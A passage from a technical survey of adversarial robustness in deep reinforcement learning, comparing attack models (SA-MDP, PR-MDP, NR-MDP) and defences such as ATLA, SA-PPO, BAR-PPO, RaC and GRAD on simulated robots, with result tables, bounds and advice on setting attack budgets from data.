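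Memory can help an agent against a fixed attacker. In the small grid world described earlier, a standard POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost cancelled the effect of the optimal attack. But a new attacker could exploit that controller, because it was computed against only one attacker. Such solvers also can't handle the simulated robots, so the paper used an LSTM, a neural network with memory, as the agent's policy.

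The next table gives the natural return and the lowest return under six types of attack. For each setup, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, memory | ATLA, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 → 1,076 | 2,559 → 976 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
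| Ant | 4,292 → 2,511 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,417 → 2,170 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

According to the paper's text, ATLA without memory beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the paper's table ATLA scores lower on both. Memory without alternating training didn't help much either: an LSTM agent trained by ordinary PPO fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. The best results came from combining alternating training, memory and a penalty like SA-PPO's.

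The paper explains this by distinguishing two weaknesses. A network can overreact to tiny changes in its input, which the penalty limits, or the policy itself can be fragile, like the parcel sorter's. In Ant, which has 111 state dimensions, the problem seems to be mostly an overreacting network, because adding the penalty raised the return under attack from 716 to 3,765. On Hopper, a larger penalty could not replace alternating training. At $\kappa=1$, SA-PPO's natural return fell to 1,436.

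Nothing guarantees that the alternation settles down, and in the parcel example it would not.

### Natural return and attacked return

Researchers still disagree about how much natural return an agent has to give up for robustness. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that training to maximise the return against the strongest attacker reduced the natural return, compared with ordinary training, by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

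They don't think this loss is inevitable, because they work in the intrinsic SA-MDP, where the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack. They attribute the loss to the search for a policy. Gradient methods stop wherever no small change improves the objective, and training against the strongest attacker creates more such points. A policy on the way to a better one may do well without an attack but terribly under one, and worst-case training then stops before reaching it. In a small example from the paper, with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies end at a poor solution of this kind.

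The proposed remedy, BARPO, uses a milder attacker that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising its return. SA-PPO searches for the same false states but only penalises the change in action probabilities, whereas BARPO trains the agent to maximise its return under the attack. The practical version, BAR-PPO, also includes the ordinary training objective. The next table compares BAR-PPO with SA-PPO and two later regularised methods, RADIAL and WocaR. Each cell gives the natural return followed by the lowest return under six attacks, and each method is represented by its median performance over 17 training runs.

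| Robot | PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 3,254 → 993 | 3,629 → 1,171 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,875 → 997 | 2,531 → 426 | 4,226 → 1,064 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,723 → 2,270 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
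| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,367 → 2,355 | 4,358 → 2,364 | 4,069 → 1,830 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

BAR-PPO beats worst-case training on both measures on every robot, so at least part of the loss came from poor training rather than a real conflict between the two goals. BAR-PPO's natural return is still 4% below PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7% below it on Ant. It is unclear from the experiments whether better training would remove this remaining trade-off or whether the goals really conflict. A real conflict is possible because the assumption behind the intrinsic SA-MDP suits continuous torques badly.

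The results also show why percentage loss alone is a poor measure of robustness. On Ant, the agent from worst-case training loses less than 4% of its return under attack, but its natural return is less than a third of PPO's.

A newer attack, PA-AD, lowered the scores again. A learned attacker chooses a direction to push the agent's action, and a gradient step finds a false observation that pushes the action that way. On Walker2d, SA-PPO scored 3,356 against the 2021 type of learned attacker but only 997 against PA-AD.

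### One penalty behind three methods

SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR come from different arguments. RADIAL minimises the ordinary training loss under pessimistic action probabilities: it gives better-than-average actions the lowest probability an attacker could cause, and worse-than-average actions the highest. WocaR trains a second critic for the return under attack and favours actions that this critic rates highly. In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound for each method on the gap $G$ between natural and worst-case return:

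$$\text{SA:}\quad G\le C'\bar D$$

$$\text{RADIAL:}\quad G\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+C_A\bar D$$

$$\text{WocaR:}\quad G\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big]+2C'\bar D$$

Here $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the agent's policy as the worst attacker distorts it, and $\bar D$ is the average total variation distance between $\pi$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ over the states that the undisturbed agent visits. The advantage $A^{\pi}$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, and $A^{\mathrm{wc}}$ does the same under attack. $C'$ is the corrected constant from the bound on the lost value, and $C_A$ is a similar constant based on the largest advantage.

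The term $\bar D$, which SA-PPO penalises, appears in all three bounds, and the paper uses this to explain why adding the SA penalty helps the other two methods. The explanation makes sense for RADIAL, because the first term of its bound estimates the damage from the changed actions as if the agent still visited the same states, and $\bar D$ covers the change in the states it visits.

However, the WocaR bound adds nothing to the SA bound. By a standard identity, its first term equals $-G$, so the inequality becomes $G\le-G+2C'\bar D$, which simplifies to the SA bound, $G\le C'\bar D$. The experiments are better evidence for combining the two methods. Adding the SA penalty to WocaR raised its lowest attacked return from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d, but lowered its natural return by 16% and 25%, respectively.

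Andam and colleagues also adjust the penalty's weight automatically during training. A designer sets how much return the agent may lose under attack, for example 20%. The weight rises while the estimated loss is above this limit and falls while the loss is below it. They call this method RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". The table again lists the natural return, then the lowest attacked return.

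| Robot | SA | RaC-SA | RADIAL + SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 → 3,796 | 4,983 → 4,802 | 5,272 → 4,614 | 5,903 → 3,728 |
| Hopper | 3,555 → 1,129 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 2,617 → 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 → 401 | 5,763 → 3,866 | 4,588 → 3,977 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

The learned weight gave a higher attacked return in four of the six comparisons. The tolerance is not a guarantee, though, as the RaC-SA agent on Hopper trained with a tolerance of 20% and lost 53% in the tests. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the tolerance applies to discounted return. The algorithm also drops some terms of the bound and estimates the largest reward from the current batch, so it can violate the constraint without detecting it. In practice the tolerance is another setting to tune, and 20% gave the most consistent results of the three values in the paper.

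Each agent in the table faced 2,328 trained attackers with different settings, compared with between 30 and 216 in earlier studies. This testing took about 1,382 processor-hours per method and robot. The paper reports the agent that did best under attack among those that passed an initial screening, so its scores show what a method can achieve with careful selection. The medians of Li and colleagues are closer to what a single training run would give.

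Four papers have tested SA-PPO on Walker2d with the same budget. Its lowest return under attack was 2,076 for the relaxation agent of 2020, 2,908 in 2021, 997 in 2025 and 401 in 2026. Both the agents and the attacks differed, so the changes cannot be attributed to stronger attacks alone. A claim that SA-PPO is robust means little without details of the agent tested and the attacks used.

### Certified returns

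A certificate gives a lower bound that holds for every permitted attack, including those not yet invented. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several kinds. CARRL (2020) calculates the lowest value that the network could assign to each action near the observed state, and picks the action for which this value is highest. This certifies the network's estimate, which may differ from the real return. CROP (2022) certifies how far an observation can move before the action changes, and can also bound the total return. ReCePS (2024) bounds the expected return directly, and the 2026 paper extends it to risk-averse agents.

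Instead of the expected return, Li and colleagues bound the exponential utility of the return $X$:

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big],\qquad\beta<0$$

This utility is roughly the mean return minus a penalty for variance. At $\beta=-0.1$, a certain return of 10 has a utility of 10, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has a utility of 5.7.

The certificate applies to a smoothed policy, which adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before choosing an action. The noise blurs the attacker's shift. If the attacker moves an observation by $\epsilon$, the noisy observations before and after the shift have a total variation distance of at most

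$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The method considers every distribution of episodes within this distance of the unattacked one and finds the lowest utility among them. That problem reduces to a convex one with only two variables. Its inputs are simulated episodes without an attack, and a safety margin for sampling error makes the result valid with 99% confidence. For attacks measured by Euclidean distance, the paper uses a different divergence that gives a tighter bound.

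Suppose an agent gets a return of 1 for a safe landing and 0 for a crash, and lands safely in 90% of episodes. The paper's Lunar Lander test, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, uses noise with $\sigma=0.05$. At that noise level, the total variation bound guarantees a success rate of 52% at $\epsilon=0.05$, 22% at $\epsilon=0.1$ and nothing at $\epsilon=0.2$. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger values of $\epsilon$ but make the agent's observations less useful.

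The budget is also much smaller than in the robot tests, where the attacker may shift every reading by $\epsilon$ at every step. Here $\epsilon$ covers the whole episode, so with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 spread evenly over 100 steps, the attacker can move each observation by only 0.01.

The derivation assumes that the attacker uses its whole budget on the first observation. Kumar and colleagues (2021), whose work the paper builds on, had shown that for Gaussian smoothing and a Euclidean budget, an attack spread over the episode reduces to one of this form. The same argument should cover stricter measures of the budget, such as the sum of all the shifts, but not looser ones. The printed pseudocode takes the exponential of the running total at every step, but the formula requires taking it only once, at the end of the episode.

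The experiments cover Lunar Lander, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a machine replacement problem. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially at large budgets. In Lunar Lander the budgets ranged up to 1, or 20 times the noise. At that size a certificate can guarantee little beyond the worst return an episode can produce, so the advantage may reflect better worst episodes rather than resistance to attack. Increasing risk aversion raised the certified bounds at first, but then the policies became too cautious and the bounds fell.

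## What each model assumes the attacker knows, wants and can do

Each model's worst-case return holds only against the attackers that the model allows. A stronger attacker can push the return below this level, while ordinary faults seldom push it that low. The models share most of their assumptions about the attacker but differ in where it acts and what limits its strength.

| Assumption | PR-MDP | NR-MDP | SA-MDP |
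|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Replaces the action | Shifts the action | Falsifies the observed state |
| Knowledge | The agent's policy and the true state | The agent's policy and the true state | The agent's policy and the true state |
| Timing | Chooses without seeing the agent's action; seeing it would not help | Chooses without seeing the agent's action; seeing it can help | Chooses before the agent acts |
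| Memory | None | None | None |
| Objective | Lowest return | Lowest return | Lowest return |
| Limit on strength | Any action, in a share α of steps on average | A share α of every action | Any state in B(s), at every step |

### Knowledge of the policy and the state

In all three models, the attacker picks its best response to the agent's policy, so it has to know that policy. Real attackers may not know it. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier attacks on game-playing agents that worked without access to the agent's network, because false images that fool one network often fool another.

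How much this knowledge helps the attacker depends on the agent. In the parcel example, an attacker that always shows "fragile" does not need to know the policy or the parcel. Against a robot that trusts the scanner, it lowers the average value over the two kinds of parcel from 10 to 5. An attacker that knows the robot trusts the scanner swaps the labels and lowers the average to 0. A robot that tosses a coin gets 5 against both attackers. The designer of a robust policy does not need to keep it secret, because its guarantee already assumes that the attacker knows it.

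The SA-MDP attacker also knows more about the world than the agent does. This assumption is pessimistic if the real attacker jams a positioning signal from outside the warehouse and has to choose a false reading without knowing where the robot is.

### Whether the attacker sees the drawn action

In the NR-MDP of Tessler and colleagues, the attacker knows the agent's probabilities but not the action that came up. If it did see the action $a$, the agent's best one-step payoff would be

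$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{b}Q_V\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)\Big]=\max_{a}\min_{b}Q_V\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)$$

The two sides are equal because an average is never larger than its largest term. The agent therefore no longer benefits from randomising and can play its best single action.

In the aisle example with $\alpha=0.2$, an attacker that sees each action picks −1 when the robot picks 1, and 1 when the robot picks −1. This cuts the random policy's average reward from 0.64 to 0.36. If the attacker sees the action in a fraction $p$ of the steps, the policy's average reward is $0.64-0.28p$.

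In the PR-MDP, seeing the agent's action changes nothing, because the attacker's best choice doesn't depend on it.

Whether it is realistic to assume that the attacker sees each command before acting depends on the threat. Malicious software on the link between controller and motors can read each command before altering it, so randomising offers no protection. A gust of wind doesn't react to individual commands. An attacker that reacts one step late gains nothing from seeing earlier commands, because a stochastic Markov policy draws a new action at every step. But if the attacker can predict the controller's random number generator, it effectively sees every draw in advance.

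### Disturbances that change slowly

In all three models, the attacker has no memory. Zhang and colleagues justify this for the SA-MDP by noting that many published attacks compute the false observation from the current state and a frozen network, so the same state always leads to the same false observation.

Real disturbances tend to persist, but the PR-MDP's independent coin flips make long failures too rare. The SA-MDP is too permissive, because its attacker can shift a position reading ten centimetres east at one step and ten centimetres west at the next, which few faulty sensors would do.

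Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit to the usual budget. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon$$

The experiments usually set $\bar\epsilon$, the limit on how much the perturbation can change between steps, to $\epsilon/5$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on its size. The attacker therefore needs ten steps to move a reading from one extreme to the other, and it has to remember its last perturbation. The limit on change has no effect when $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more.

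The extra limit can't make the worst case worse, provided an attacker without it may also use memory, because every sequence that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked an agent trained with WocaR, the attack did much of its damage at $\bar\epsilon=0.02$, and the agent's return rose as they loosened the limit. Their explanation is that a restricted attacker has fewer options to search, so it finds a damaging one more easily. If that is right, the less restricted attackers missed the worst attack, and the returns other papers report under similar learned attacks may be too high.

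Their defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agent policies and another of attacker policies. Each round has three steps:

1. Measure the return of every agent policy against every attacker, which gives a table of payoffs.
2. Solve the table as a zero-sum game. The solution is a random mixture of policies for each side.
3. Train a new agent policy against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the agents' mixture, and add both to the collections.

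Training stops when neither side's new policy does noticeably better than its current mixture. This avoids the endless cycle of the parcel example. Once the robot has one policy that trusts the scanner and one that reverses it, and the attacker has one that swaps the labels and one that leaves them alone, the solution gives each policy a probability of one half. The robot then averages 5, as it does with the coin toss. Liang and colleagues prove convergence for tasks with a fixed number of steps and a finite list of actions, where training must eventually run out of new deterministic policies to add. Their experiments use continuous torques, so the proof doesn't cover them.

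Tests of GRAD used five simulated robots and reported the median of ten training runs. Under slowly changing attacks on the observations, GRAD's return was on average 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. For attacks on the action, the baselines included agents trained in the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP. On Humanoid, GRAD beat the baselines by 17% under ordinary action attacks and by 40% under slowly changing ones.

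In another test with perturbed observations, each perturbation had to stay close to the mean of the previous ten. The table gives the average returns. PA-ATLA refers to alternating training with the PA-AD attacker.

| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
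| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD performs best on every robot, though on HalfCheetah the gap is smaller than the spread between episodes. Some of its advantage may come from extra training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on the other two, while the alternating-training baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the robot.

Zouitine, Bertoin and Clavier (2024) raise the same concern about robust MDPs in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, arguing that rectangular uncertainty sets rarely match reality and make policies overly conservative. They let several disturbances depend on one another and on time, and report a better trade-off between performance and robustness than earlier deep methods in environments with such disturbances.

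### Attackers with other goals

A guarantee on the return against an attacker that minimises it also holds against equally strong attackers with any other goal, because none of them can lower the return further. The guarantee does not cover harm that the reward leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that lures the agent to a state of the attacker's choice and interferes at only some steps. A thief could use such an attack to make the warehouse robot take one valuable parcel to an unguarded door. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 100 in a normal shift and its designer can guarantee at least 80 under attack. If the robot still earns 99 after diverting the parcel, the guarantee holds even though the theft succeeded.

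The designer could add a large penalty for deliveries to the wrong door, so that the theft lowers the return. This works only for harms the designer thinks of in advance. The alternative is to model the attacker's own goal, as McMahan and colleagues do.

Assuming a hostile attacker can also make the agent too cautious. In the ledge example, where the faults are random, the robot takes the detour at a lower fault rate than it should. A strong attacker can even stop the agent from learning the task, as may have happened on the inverted pendulum.

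### Attacks that leave the task solvable

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses a narrow bridge to illustrate the problem of choosing how strong attacks should be during training. Strong attacks near the bridge teach the agent to avoid it if there is another route, but make the task impossible if the agent has to cross. No fixed strength suits both cases, so the paper's method adapts the strength to each state.

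An attack preserves a fraction $\rho$ of the reward if the best response to it still achieves

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\rho\,\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q_{\text{nominal}}$ is the best achievable value without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable value under the strongest permitted one. The paper calls this fraction $\alpha$, but it is unrelated to the attack share.

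In the ledge example, the ledge is worth 10 without an attack and 0 if the attacker has full control there, while the detour is worth 8 either way. With $\rho=0.6$, the attack must leave the ledge a value of at least 6, so the attacker may replace at most 40% of the actions there. On the detour it may replace all of them, because this does not lower the detour's value. The robot takes the detour because 8 is more than 6. If the detour is closed, the ledge still has a value of 6, whereas an attacker with full control would reduce the value of every policy to 0. Above $\rho=0.8$, the robot stays on the ledge even if the detour is open. Tessler and colleagues had suggested that the attack share could vary with the state, and this rule is one way to set that share.

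The result also depends on the strongest permitted attack. If the attacker could reduce the detour to 0 as well, $\rho=0.6$ would leave values of 6 for the ledge and 4.8 for the detour, and the robot would take the ledge at any positive $\rho$. The paper proves that whenever the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the ordinary optimal policy remains optimal under the adapted attack. The agent can still learn to recover from disturbances, but it gains nothing by choosing safer routes.

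In a small grid world with attacks on the transitions, ordinary robust value iteration avoided the path to the goal, while the adapted version with $\rho=0.3$ reached the goal.

For neural networks, the paper's method trains a critic that takes the attack's size as an extra input. At each step, it tries 40 sizes, finds the largest that preserves enough of the estimated return, and draws the actual size at random on a scale set by that largest size. Because the best response to each attack is unknown, the critic evaluates a slowly updated copy of the agent instead.

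The experiments cover only observation attacks on HalfCheetah, with three random seeds. Agents trained with $\rho$ between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across a wide range of attack sizes, and $\rho=0.6$ was best. Agents trained at one fixed size did well at that size but much less well at clearly smaller or larger ones. A worst-case guarantee at one budget covers every smaller budget, but the training attack always used its full size, so these agents never practised against smaller errors. Training with random sizes helped, though not as much as adapting them. The main tests used a single-gradient-step attack, which is far weaker than a learned attacker, so the results are weak evidence about the worst case.

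Liang and colleagues address the same training problem more simply, by gradually raising both of their limits from zero during the first half of training. This gives the agent time to become competent, but the increase doesn't depend on whether the agent is on a bridge or open ground.

### Limits per step and per episode

Neither $\alpha$ nor $\epsilon$ limits the total interference in an episode. In the PR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$ and 100-step episodes, the attacker controls 10 steps on average, but 16 or more in about 4% of episodes. In the NR-MDP and the SA-MDP, the attacker can interfere at every step.

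A real attacker may have to stop early to avoid detection, and this can change which policy is best. A parcel robot that trusts its scanner has a value of 0 if the attacker can swap every label. An attacker limited to three swaps does the most damage by swapping the first three labels, which reduces the robot's value from 10 to 7.29. Trusting the scanner beats the coin toss as long as the attacker can swap at most six labels. To include such a limit in the SA-MDP, the modeller would have to add the number of remaining swaps to the state and hide it from the agent.

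### One budget for every reading

Most tests of the SA-MDP use the same $\epsilon$ for every reading and every state. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) show in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* that errors in different readings can have very different effects on an agent's return. They took a PPO agent trained on Hopper, with an average return of 3,548, and added a constant error to one reading at a time. The table gives the return for five of the eleven readings.

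| Reading with the error | Error of 0.2 | Error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,576 | 3,584 |
| Foot joint velocity | 2,966 | 1,744 |
| Height | 2,169 | 1,094 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,035 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,396 | 415 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle did no harm, while the same error in its angular velocity reduced the robot's return by 88%. All the errors were constant and positive, so a negative or changing error in the angle might still be harmful.

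The same budget can also harm some agents much more than others. On HalfCheetah with $\epsilon=0.2$, the strongest of four attacks lowered ordinary PPO's discounted return of 422 by 399 and SA-PPO's return of 349 by 12.

Chen and colleagues therefore start from the loss that the user will tolerate. Given a limit $\beta$ on the loss of discounted return, they look for the largest set of the form

$$B_r(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|\le r_i(s)\ \text{for every reading } i\}$$

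that keeps the worst loss within $\beta$. The exact problem is intractable because an attack changes which states the agent visits. They approximate the loss near each state by a quadratic function and add a penalty for large changes in the agent's action probabilities. This gives a formula for the budgets:

$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

Here $g_i$ measures how steeply the expected quality of the agent's action changes with reading $i$, $M_i$ bounds the curvature, and $\kappa$ is a single number that depends on $\beta$. Readings that strongly affect performance get small budgets.

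They tested the sets on three robots, four training methods and four values of $\beta$, 48 combinations in all. In 77% of these combinations, the largest loss under any of four attacks stayed within $\beta$, and in 85% it stayed within $1.25\beta$. The method was least reliable at the highest tolerance, $\beta=40$, where the loss exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 cases and reached 128 in two of them. The penalty also needs its own weight for each robot and training method, and without it the losses were usually far above $\beta$.

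A tolerance in discounted return can also be misleading. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 300 steps away is given only about 5% of the weight of an immediate one. On Hopper with $\beta=40$, the SA-PPO agent lost at most 31 in discounted return, within the limit, but its total reward per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198 under the PA-AD attack.

These sets describe how much error a particular policy can tolerate, not how much error its sensors will produce. A steadier policy gets a larger set, so the sets are a poor common test for comparing agents. Chen and colleagues use them only to evaluate finished policies and haven't tested them in training.

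### Setting α and ε from data

In Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments, $\epsilon$ applies to normalised readings and ranges from 0.05 on Walker2d to 1.5 on Reacher, a simulated arm. Normalising usually means dividing each reading by its standard deviation, so the same $\epsilon$ allows physical errors of different sizes in different readings.

Suppose the warehouse robot's position has a standard deviation of 8 metres and its speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. The sensors are accurate to within 10 centimetres and 5 centimetres per second, or 0.0125 and 0.1 after normalisation. A uniform ball needs $\epsilon=0.1$ to cover both errors, but it then allows position errors of up to 80 centimetres. Separate budgets for position and speed avoid this. The SA-MDP allows them because $B(s)$ can have any shape, and the budgets can also vary with the state, for example if the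 position sensor works badly between high shelves.

Random sensor noise often has no maximum, so the user has to decide how often an error may fall outside $B(s)$. If the noise is normal and the robot takes ten readings per second, an error exceeds a budget of three standard deviations about every 37 seconds, and a budget of five about once in two days. The user can estimate $\bar\epsilon$ from the same records by measuring how much the error changes from one reading to the next.

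For the PR-MDP, the natural estimate of $\alpha$ is the share of steps at which the motors did not do what the controller commanded. If 3,000 independent steps pass without a failure, $\alpha$ is below about 0.001 with 95% confidence. If failures come in runs, as when a motor jams, it is better to add the jam to the state than to raise $\alpha$.

For the NR-MDP, the user can compare each command $a$ with the action $u$ that the motors performed. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the smallest attack share that explains the difference is

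$$\alpha=\frac{a-u}{1+a}\ \text{ if } u<a,\qquad \alpha=\frac{u-a}{1-a}\ \text{ if } u>a$$

In an NR-MDP, a command of 0.8 that comes out as 0.62 requires $\alpha=0.1$. A command of 0.9 that comes out as 0.98 has a smaller error but requires $\alpha=0.8$, because the attacker can hardly strengthen an action already near the limit. The symmetric attack with a fixed maximum shift is a better model for motors that often overshoot.

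The formula also relates $\alpha$ to weight. If the motors only have to accelerate the robot's mass, a robot 25% heavier than expected responds to full torque as the expected robot would to a torque of 0.8, which corresponds to $\alpha=0.1$. A lighter robot responds to full torque as if the torque were above 1, which no value of $\alpha$ can represent.

Tessler and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.1$ because it worked well in training on Hopper, not because it matched how often real motors lose commands. A user can tune the training value the same way, but should test the finished agent at the values of $\alpha$ measured on the real machine.
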